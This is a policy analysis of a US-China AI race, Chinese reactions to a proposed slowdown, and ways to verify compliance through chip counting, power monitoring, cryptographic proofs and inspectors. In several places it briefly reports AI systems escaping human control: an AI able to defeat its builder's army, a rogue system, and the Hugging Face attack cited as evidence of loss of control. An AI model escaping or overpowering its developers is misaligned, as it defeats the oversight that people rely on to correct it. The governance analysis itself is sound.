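An AI model that finds flaws in American banking software so that engineers can fix them could also find flaws in Chinese software. Beijing cannot tell from outside how the Americans intend to use it, and may decide it needs one too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead. They also warn that even an unjustified fear of a disarming first strike could make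 states quick to attack in a crisis.

In a stag hunt, two cautious governments can end up racing because they misread each other's intentions. Better information about those intentions would help, but not in a deadlock, where each side would only confirm that the other wants to race.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

A well-known model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) seems to count against transparency. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins, then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins without one, so e measures the enmity between teams. When μ is high,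 skill matters more than risk-taking.

Take two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, so that each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. By the model's formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front, but a team that cannot see the gap has less reason to do so because it does not know whether this would decide the race.

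Fewer teams and less enmity also help. With five teams instead of two, the danger rises to at least 60%, whatever the teams know. With two fully informed teams, halving the enmity cuts the danger from 42% to 23%.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues is a weak argument against inspections. Its teams learn how capable their rivals are, while an inspector under a slowdown would mainly learn whether a country was keeping to a limit. The model also includes no agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. The United States and China couldn't go back to being ignorant of each other's capabilities anyway, since anyone can test the AI models they release. More information doesn't always raise the danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that it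 has two opposing effects, one of which is that states compete less when they discover they are far apart.

Still, the result is a reason to design inspections to limit what they reveal about capability. If the pact collapsed, two countries that had learned they were nearly tied might race harder than before. Counting chips and checking what they were used for would reveal less about capability than testing unreleased models.

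### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own aims. They start from two assumptions that people who favour racing usually make. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, know this, and care most about survival. From these they derive three dangers:

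- War. If an American project threatened to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, Beijing would have a reason to attack before it was finished. If Chinese spies could steal the work, China would keep pace and the United States would gain little. If they could not, an attack would become more likely.
- Loss of control. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. A decisive advantage would probably require very fast progress, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system.
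- Concentrated power. The few people in charge of such a system could dominate their own country as well as others, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each would hold back if it expected the other to, so verification could be "far from perfect" and still be enough.

How confident a country must be that its rival will slow down depends on the danger. With the stag hunt scores above, a country should slow down if it is more than about 32% confident that its rival will. If the risk of losing control were 12% instead of 20%, that threshold would rise to about 73%. In the paper's own example, an American government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. The government considers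 Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would too. Adding the risk of war would lower that figure, but the example shows that a government can take the danger seriously and still race.

The argument also works only on people who accept its assumptions. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, in which case they would not fear a race enough to avoid it. Concentrated power may worry American voters more than it worries Chinese leaders, who already hold a great deal of it.

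A more practical objection is about what a treaty would cover. Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general would fail, because civilian and military uses are so hard to separate. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence, because they expect it to need huge data centres unlike those used for most civilian work. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with much less compute. By 2026 the distinction between civilian work and building superintelligence already looks doubtful, because Claude is a commercial product that also writes most of the code at a company trying to build better AI.

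### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*The Manhattan Trap* treats the possibility of an attack as a reason to cooperate. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a deterrence strategy on it. (Wang is Alexandr Wang, who placed the "AI War" advertisement in 2025.) They expect rivals to sabotage any country's bid for dominance through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

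The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on a rival's laboratories, then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail. If that did not work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres' power and cooling systems, and then bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to a voluntary moratorium, which they expect to fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. Deterrence does not need a treaty. It also deals with breakout better than a threat to resume racing, because a successful attack stops the cheater's project, so the rival does not have to overtake it.

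Rendall and colleagues question whether a government would carry out the threat. They doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity". They allow that a government might risk nuclear war, as President Kennedy did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, though by then there might be little time left.

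Secrecy is also a problem for the strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert sabotage because training runs often go wrong anyway, so an attack might pass for bad luck. But if the victim does mistake it for bad luck, the attack won't deter anyone. An open attack would make the threat clear, but it would be much more likely to start a war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers it possible either that countries would escalate or that the threat alone would lead them to police themselves.

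Hendrycks and colleagues say that this kind of deterrence is already the default, but later events give that claim little support. American companies spent 2026 openly trying to automate AI research, and no publicly known sabotage stopped them. Perhaps Beijing did not think they had gone far enough to justify an attack, but in that case nobody knows what would, and deterrence works badly when the other side has to guess.

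Under the strategy, rivals would make that line clear and accept inspections, so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs chatbots. A government relying on sabotage would therefore need much the same information about its rival's data centres as one relying on a treaty.

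## How Beijing sees a slowdown

The Chinese government has not publicly accepted or rejected a mutual slowdown. Chinese officials say that AI must stay under human control and that they are willing to discuss its risks with Washington, but they object to the export controls that American proposals would keep in place. State media, scholars and engineers have been blunter, and foreign reports sometimes attribute their views to "Beijing".

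### Who replied to Amodei

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published the essay calling for a slowdown. The next day, a commentary in the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, called it a 冷战剧本, a "Cold War script" or "playbook". Beijing Daily reposted the Chinese text that afternoon. The phrase came from the Global Times commentary, not a ministry, though the headline of Stan's article attributed it to Beijing.

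The foreign ministry replied a day later and said much less. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). In the remarks Xinhua reported, Guo did not say whether China would slow down.

The commerce ministry has used harsher language, but on a different subject, American accusations of distillation. On September 9, three days before the essay, it accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power", according to a translation of its *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). In the same statement, the ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI and threatened countermeasures if Washington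 punished Chinese companies.

Even the Global Times commentary describes loss of control as a problem facing all of humanity. It mainly objects to the order of Amodei's plan, which would deny China chips and stop distillation before seeking a joint slowdown. The commentary argues that pacing makes no sense without China, and that shutting China out would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", as quoted in English in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

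Amodei wrote in his essay that his measures would slow China enough "to widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a passage quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that this contradicts the essay's appeal for Chinese cooperation. Amodei would answer that a larger lead gives the United States time to be careful and gives Beijing a reason to negotiate. But a Chinese official could accept all of the essay's claims about AI's dangers and still see the plan as an attempt to weaken China before negotiating.

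The state press had criticized Anthropic before the company proposed a pause. On June 1, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) accused it of advising Washington on how to contain China's AI sector, a role "clearly outside its lane". Anthropic published its pause proposal on June 4. The next day, Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, said that AI was not "the exclusive domain of major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Xinhua says only that Mao was answering a question related to AI, so the remark may not have been a response to Anthropic.

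### Two conditions for talks

The most specific Chinese terms came from Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. On August 30, it set out conditions for "substantive" talks with the United States, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

The post first called for distinguishing genuine security threats from technological competition, and then for Washington to prove that any rules would apply equally to American companies. The United States should investigate its own companies and subject them to third-party audits before asking China to restrict model releases, according to a translation of the post in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

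The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, thinks the United States already mostly meets the condition about equal rules. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. In June the administration used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, which took them off the market for weeks, but left Chinese open-weight models alone. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models. The think tank's assessment seems a little generous, because the Illinois audits don't start until January 2028 and Chinese officials can't check whether the secret federal reviews treat companies equally.

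Separating security from competition is harder. Both governments could probably agree that helping terrorists make a biological weapon is a security threat, and Beijing would presumably want to classify most disputes over chips and distillation as competition. But recursive self-improvement is both, because a system that speeds up AI research is what Amodei fears most and the biggest commercial advantage a company could have. If Beijing classified it as competition, the two sides would have little left to slow down.

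The Center for American Progress also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm. The proposal could lead to bans on particular capabilities, which might be useful but would not limit the overall speed of development.

An unofficial post lets Beijing suggest terms without committing to them. Four days after the post appeared, Xiao wrote that Beijing had not yet publicly stated a clear agenda for the dialogue, and that this left the United States to shape most of the proposals.

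### Xi's speech in Shanghai

The clearest statement from China's leadership is Xi Jinping's keynote speech at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, published as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, from DigiChina, a forum of specialists run from Stanford University, interpreted his decision to speak there as a sign of how much AI matters to the government.

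The first of Xi's four points was about openness and open-source AI. The second was about risk and included the demand that AI stay "always under human control". Xi also spoke of refining measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements by Chinese leaders. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, all of which a country could have without slowing AI research.

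In the same point, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others, as China Daily's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reported. Chinese officials often use such language about American export controls. Americans who quote only Xi's words about human control therefore leave out his request for fewer security restrictions on trade.

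### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it at the 2025 conference, and Xi promoted it at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders later that year, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). DW reported that twelve signatories are Asian and ten are African, and that the rest include Russia, Brazil and Cuba. The United States, Britain and the European Union did not join.

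Its stated purpose is to guide the "sound and orderly development" of AI for the benefit of all humanity. Shanghai plans to use the headquarters to promote open-source AI, according to the city government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Chinese ministries supply the staff, and that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

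The organisation could not run a slowdown by itself, because China is the only member with companies near the frontier. But it shows what many other governments want from AI diplomacy. When the United Nations consulted widely before its own AI meeting in July, governments ranked help building their AI abilities first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Free models and training courses offer a country with little AI of its own much more than a slowdown does, unless it also fears the risks.

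The United States has a rival group, Pax Silica, which has 24 signatories and aims to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. Countries can join both groups, as Kazakhstan has.

Beijing's support for open-weight models makes a slowdown harder for it to accept. Xi called open-source AI a "historic opportunity", and the commerce ministry points out that American companies use Chinese models. If an open-weight model turns out to be dangerous, the company that released it cannot withdraw it as it could a closed model, because it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Any strict limit on releases would go against a policy that Xi has personally endorsed and that wins China customers and friends abroad.

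### What Chinese scholars make of it

Xiao, the Tsinghua researcher who described the gap between expertise and authority, is among the most willing to cooperate. Xiao groups proposals for the dialogue under three headings from the International AI Safety Report. The most promising area is misuse by terrorists and criminals, where the two governments could agree on a "negative list" of cyber activities that neither would accept. A joint working group on malfunctions of frontier systems could compare tests and discuss when a model is fit to release. The third area, wider effects on society such as harm to children and lost jobs, is probably the least sensitive politically. Xiao also wants both sides to avoid new sanctions just before they meet.

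None of these proposals limits how fast AI advances. Xiao is willing to cooperate, but not on Amodei's plan. Ten days after publishing the proposals, Xiao told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models to protect Anthropic's competitive advantage.

In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai examined Anthropic's earlier proposal at length. They repeat the familiar argument about the timing of Anthropic's share sale. They add that the company released two more advanced models five days after proposing the pause, and that Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter calling for one. The researchers suspect that warnings about danger also signal to investors how powerful the company's models are.

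They also argue that a pause would not work, because companies can train models secretly in private data centres and models might advance by several generations while diplomats negotiated. They add that no agreement could cover all of the thousands of start-ups and academic groups working on AI. This last objection is the weakest, because very few of those groups have enough compute to train a frontier model.

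The Fudan researchers' strongest point is about the American military. Anthropic defended limits on military use against the Pentagon, but those limits still allow foreign intelligence work. The researchers cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic sent six engineers to help the NSA use Anthropic's Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. China is an obvious target of such operations. Beijing would want to know whether a pause covered the NSA's work, and Anthropic has no power to promise that it would.

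The researchers conclude that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily. But much of their criticism concerns a pause that companies arrange by themselves, which they say would fail without enforcement by states. They could hold this view and still want governments to negotiate a pause.

Other scholars worry about how a slowdown would affect China's position. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan, says AI governance should not become a tool "to lock in existing technological advantages" (quoted in Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that portraying AI as dangerous raises the valuations of the companies that make it. But Liu added that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

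### What "loss of control" means in China

According to the Center for American Progress, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that the Chinese have many definitions of "loss of control". The meaning varies in the Chinese statements above. The Global Times' warning about loss of control in global AI development referred to countries failing to coordinate their work. Xi demanded human control and also called for preventing "abuses and malicious use", in which people do the harm. In Chinese rules for computer systems, "secure and controllable" has also meant technology that a foreign supplier cannot tamper with or cut off.

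An American negotiator worried about rogue AI could therefore get a joint statement on preventing loss of control and find afterwards that the Chinese side understood it as a commitment to fight cybercrime or buy domestic chips. Agreeing on a description of a specific event would be clearer. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposes that American officials begin talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who calls the attack "by far the most visceral evidence" so far of what losing control could look like.

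### DeepSeek and Z.ai

The heads of Chinese companies talk about safety more than they used to. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have recently spoken about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. According to Xiao, both stressed long-term development, safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Xiao does not mention either of them asking for slower development.

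Liang's earlier statements suggest different priorities. In a 2024 interview, he said that DeepSeek's goal was AGI and that its problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. A proposal that keeps the embargo is unlikely to win DeepSeek's support.

Z.ai has gone further on paper. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, joined American companies in promising not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below a set threshold. But each company sets its own threshold, and the promise is voluntary.

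A DeepSeek engineer, Liu Shengyu, gave a more personal view in a blog post that spread widely in September. Liu expects AI to match him at his own specialist programming within six months to a year, and he mourns the loss. He says he keeps working because other companies would build the same thing anyway and he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He does not trust Anthropic to share the most advanced AI, and compares Anthropic controlling such a system to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first.

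Americans make much the same argument about China, but Liu applies it to companies. This is one engineer's opinion, not DeepSeek's policy. But Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) found overwhelming support for Liu on forums where Chinese engineers gather, and sympathetic coverage in prominent media, including a state-owned outlet. Zhang thinks Chinese observers often look for hidden commercial or anti-Chinese motives and underestimate how sincerely Americans like Amodei hold their beliefs. A Chinese acquaintance who works around AI could hardly believe Amodei's worldview was so simple when Zhang explained it. Such observers would probably suspect a hidden motive even in a fair offer.

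### How far the state can direct the companies

The Chinese state can stop a company quickly. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. Companies also respond to official signals. Xiao writes that Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a national database reported an alleged backdoor in it.

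Chinese companies must also put their models through government safety and content reviews before release. Hajdari notes that the rules do not cover changes made afterwards, and that many laboratories lack the compute for extensive safety training. The reviews also do little to restrict research, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt work kept in-house, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen.

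Beijing could probably impose a training limit faster than Washington could, since it does not need votes from an opposition party or worry much about lawsuits. But the limit would restrain the companies Beijing relies on to catch up with the United States.

### Does the Party have its own reason to slow down?

The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party has its own reason to fear uncontrolled AI, because it cares most about staying in power and a rogue system causing chaos across China could threaten its rule. The Party probably believes that it can manage Chinese laboratories, so it would worry more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. If so, Beijing has a selfish reason to want American restraint and can negotiate for it without trusting Washington.

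Official statements besides Xi's also fit this reading. At Davos in 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of "reckless competition among countries." The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, has called for faster work on a system for managing AI risks, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China also has a counterpart to Western AI safety institutes, CnAISDA, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems.

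This evidence is suggestive but not strong. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours a halt to advanced AI and chose its quotations to show promising signs. The account of what the Party fears is an American think tank's inference. A government that fears American AI mainly wants the United States to slow down, and would accept limits on itself only if it could not get American restraint by conceding less.

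On the other reading, Beijing sees a slowdown as a way to keep China second, and safety talk as cover for containment. It has some reason to. Suppose China is eight months behind and both countries drop to half their normal pace. China would take 16 months instead of eight to reach today's American level, and the gap in ability would stay the same. A complete pause would also preserve the gap for as long as the pause lasted. Under a common ceiling on model capability, however, American companies would have to stop at the limit while Chinese ones caught up. China's objection to being locked into second place is therefore strong against an equal cut in speed but much weaker against a common ceiling.

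Export controls make the suspicion worse. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier compute. Some outsiders are just as suspicious of Beijing. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), published in The Strategist by an Australian security institute, calls China's diplomacy largely self-serving and aimed at catching up.

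Both readings may be right. The Party can fear both a rogue American system and permanent inferiority, and Xi's second point in Shanghai addressed both. Negotiators mainly need to know which fear would guide Beijing's decisions when the two conflict.

### Conduct that would help to tell

Beijing can make speeches without giving anything up, so actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of its views. One such action would be holding back a strong Chinese open-weight model because of its capabilities rather than its possible political output. The Center for American Progress reports that some experts heard a hint of such limits in Xi's speech. Blocking a model would hurt Chinese companies where they compete best. It would still not be conclusive, since a company might also close its models to earn more from them, or a government might want to keep them from foreigners.

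A limit on training would be stronger evidence of a willingness to slow down. If Beijing capped large training runs, or made companies finish safety tests before using a new model for AI research, it would give up some of its chance to catch up and get little commercial benefit in return. Outsiders would have to check that the rule was what held companies back, because a shortage of chips could also lead them to train smaller models.

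China's private requests also matter, though less. Looser chip controls were reportedly among Xi's top requests in September, which fits the fear of staying second, but a government that was afraid of AI would probably want more chips too. Requests for details of American AI accidents, along with offers to report China's own, would be more revealing. Beijing would have little reason to admit that a Chinese system had escaped its developers unless it took the danger seriously, because the admission would be embarrassing and wouldn't help China catch up.

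## How compliance could be checked

The United States and China could both say they had slowed down but mean different things. A laboratory might train fewer models but put more compute into each, or delay its releases while its internal research continued at full speed. Before anyone can check compliance, negotiators have to define a slowdown precisely enough that a claim to have slowed down is either true or false.

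Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples of claims that could be checked. A company could claim that certain chips are only doing inference (running a finished model rather than training a new one), that the model it uses for its own AI research passed agreed tests, or that a training run is following agreed code and data. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification tools, so it has an interest in such claims, but they are much easier to test than a claim to have "slowed down". A company's claim that it has kept to a limit on training compute, such as no run above 10^25 FLOP, is also easier to test. Naci Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, adds a rule that companies must get a model approved before using it, even internally. Cankaya expects the rules that China and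 the United States end up discussing to depend largely on which ones they can verify.

A verifier has to find AI chips and determine what they are doing, and most methods help with only one of these jobs. Finding chips is necessary because a claim such as "nobody in this country has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP" covers chips the verifier may never have heard of, whereas "these chips only do inference" covers only chips it already knows about.

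In November 2026, twelve American, European and Chinese researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* for the Safe AI Forum. The paper (Shih, Song et al., 2026) describes three complementary approaches. Roughly, oversight-based verification relies on people with access, such as inspectors and whistleblowers; proof-based verification relies on mathematics and on records that are hard to fake; and infrastructure-based verification relies on chips, cables, buildings and power supplies. Shih and colleagues caution that some methods are much more mature than others.

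It helps that Chinese researchers contributed, because a method that only one side trusts is of little use. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University also argues, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, that AI systems should produce tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and that outsiders should not have to take the developer's word for these records.

### Finding the chips

The number of chips a training run needs depends on how long the developer is willing to wait:

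chips = total FLOP / (useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds)

An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, but a training run might get only 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. Over 100 days, one chip does about 3.5 × 10^21 useful operations, so a run of 10^27 operations needs about 290,000 chips. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run needs about 400 megawatts, roughly the average use of 330,000 American homes.

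The last column below uses rough judgements from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025).

| Training run over 100 days | Chips | Power | Could another country find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 400 megawatts | Yes, they are hard to hide |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | Probably |
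| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | Unclear |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | Doubtful |

The largest of these runs would take about a quarter of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and China's Horinger site would need almost a year to finish it. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling units and power lines of such a site, often before the chips arrive. Satellites and signals intelligence are examples of what governments call national technical means, their own ways of monitoring another country from outside. These methods work today and don't need the other country's permission.

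The smallest run would need about 37 servers, which could fit in one room and would draw no more power than a large office building. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast, so by their figures the run would need fewer than 120 chips.

Satellites show the size of a data centre better than its purpose, and even the size is uncertain. Epoch AI's estimated range for Horinger was too wide to determine whether the site was under a cap of 100,000 H100s. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states can learn the broad outlines of each other's computing from outside, but can't reliably tell what the computers are doing.

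A cheater could also use fewer chips for longer, or spread them across many sites. The 10^27 run needs only 29,000 chips if it takes 1,000 days. A hundred sites with 2,900 chips each would be much harder to find than one site with 290,000. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which developers learn to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency.

Counting chips at the factory helps account for those used at small sites, because inspectors don't have to find the sites first. Few companies make the essential parts and equipment. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. AI Frontiers proposes requiring the leading chip producers to hand over their production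 and sales records, so that inspectors could compare them with the chips each country declares. This would work less well for smuggled chips, which appear in the records under the wrong owner, and for chips made in China, unless Beijing opened its factories to inspectors.

Even a careful inventory of AI chips will miss some. Suppose a country has a million chips and inspectors account for 99% of them. The missing 10,000 could finish a 10^24 FLOP training run in three days and a 10^26 run in about 290 days, but a 10^27 run would take them eight years. A 1% error would therefore be tolerable under a limit of 10^27 FLOP but would make a limit of 10^24 unenforceable.

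A registry would list the location and serial number of every chip in clusters above a certain size, and inspectors could visit to count them. This takes little new technology, but it needs the host's consent and only confirms that declared chips are where they should be. To look for undeclared chips, inspectors would also need the right to visit undeclared sites, which arms-control negotiators call challenge inspections.

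### Finding out what the chips are doing

Without special tools, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about what it is computing, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Most technical work on verification is an attempt to build those tools. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at a workshop to compare them (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026).

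In one method, the operator logs every job, including the model, the input and the output. Network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, give the verifier a separate record of what went in and out. The verifier then picks some jobs at random, reruns them on a computer that both sides trust, and compares the results. If 1% of the log entries were false, rerunning 300 random jobs would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of exposing at least one. Amodo is building a pilot of such a system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

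Rerunning jobs catches false records but not missing ones. A chip could do 20 hours of honest, logged work each day and spend the other four on a secret training run. The author of *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* would be confident that checks on inference substantially slowed hidden training only if they met at least one of three standards:

- The operator accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computation, through a proof that the chips' processing power or memory was busy with declared work.
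- The verifier wipes the chips' memory every few minutes. Training builds up small changes to a model over days or weeks, and a wipe destroys the changes unless the operator has stored them elsewhere.
- Rerunning outputs leaves almost no room for hidden messages, less than 0.01% of the capacity of the channel. The same model can give slightly different results on different machines, and an operator could hide data in the differences.

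The author knew of no prototype that met any of these.

Measuring the current a chip draws offers a way to check its workload without relying on the operator's logs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a Rogowski coil, a loop placed around a cable to measure its current, to record a chip for 23.4 hours while it was idle, training or doing inference. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the permitted work only, so that anything unfamiliar would raise an alarm. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, even when Kimpson tried five ways of disguising them. When training alternated with declared inference, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

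The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips, each with its own coil, would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips changing at once, since a big training run uses many chips together, but one false alarm is too little data to judge how well that would work.

Kimpson found a worse weakness in the reference recording. If the operator secretly trained a model while the verifier was recording "permitted" work, the monitor learned to treat training as normal and could then miss it without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to supervise that recording closely, so this method still needs people on site.

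Verifiers could also limit what chips can do by allowing only slow cables between them, and inspectors can check the cables. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, at least with the algorithms of 2025, so chips connected this way could serve customers but not train a large model. This would stop working if developers found ways to train with much less communication.

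Devices built into chips could eventually report how the chips are used or shut them down if they don't have permission to run. Some recent Nvidia chips already support confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a protected area and issues a signed statement about which program it ran. The Oxford initiative considers this usable today on a limited scale for work that is not very sensitive. Securing the chips against a rival government that physically possesses them is much harder. Scher and colleagues expect that mechanisms able to do this would take two to five years to develop, while less secure versions could be available in months. Adding the mechanisms to existing chips might take one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

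### What a proof can show

Some cryptographic techniques let a company run an agreed program on its private data and show a verifier the result without revealing the data. Lawfare explains that the verifier can be certain the company ran the right program on the right data. An AI laboratory could use these techniques to show that it had followed a rule while keeping its model secret.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system called FlashProve. The company first commits to a particular model, which fixes the model without revealing it. It can then attach to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help check compliance with pacing requirements.

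Cryptographic proofs would suit a rule like the company's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in AI research. A proof could show that an answer came from last month's model rather than the new one, but it could not show that nobody had also run the new model on other chips. Cryptography can make it practically impossible to misreport declared work, but the verifier still has to establish that all work was declared.

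A looser method would be enough for some rules. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its compute by type of work and publish the shares. In their example, research to make models more capable takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it, and the freed compute can go to serving customers or other uses. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel their work. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

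If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the method could easily distinguish 66% from 20%, which makes it promising for pacing. But it would be useless for enforcing a low limit on individual training runs, because 6% of a company's 500,000 chips is 30,000 chips, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in under 100 days.

### People inside the laboratories

AI Frontiers argues that compliance could be checked with current technology through "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could read internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, question employees and examine the hardware, but could not change anything. Most AI companies already record their experiments and much of what their employees do on screen, so inspectors would mostly need permission to read existing records. AI systems could help them search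 these records.

An inspector with that access could check rules that satellites and power sensors cannot, such as a ban on letting AI agents start training runs by themselves, but the access would considerably weaken secrecy. The evaluators Amodei wants inside companies would have similar access, but it is easier for a company to accept an evaluator it chose, such as METR, than for a government to admit inspectors from its main rival.

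A reader commenting on the AI Frontiers essay objected that a classified site would never be open to inspectors. This is the plan's most serious weakness. Inspectors may learn a great deal about Anthropic and DeepSeek but nothing about a secret government project, unless chip records show that some chips are missing.

Employees can report on places that inspectors cannot reach. The UN scientific advisers' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection alongside software and hardware methods, and warns that companies' self-reports do not replace outside checks. Scher and colleagues propose that countries offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe passage, and that inspectors interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics.

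A large secret project is more likely than a small one to be reported by its own staff. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model lists 199 authors. If each member of a team that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 86%. For a team of ten, it would be under 10%. The 1% is a made-up figure, and a government could lower the real one by choosing loyal staff and threatening them. Relying on staff reports may also favour China, since a Chinese engineer would probably take a greater risk by reporting to foreigners than an American one would.

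### Inspectors now or instruments later

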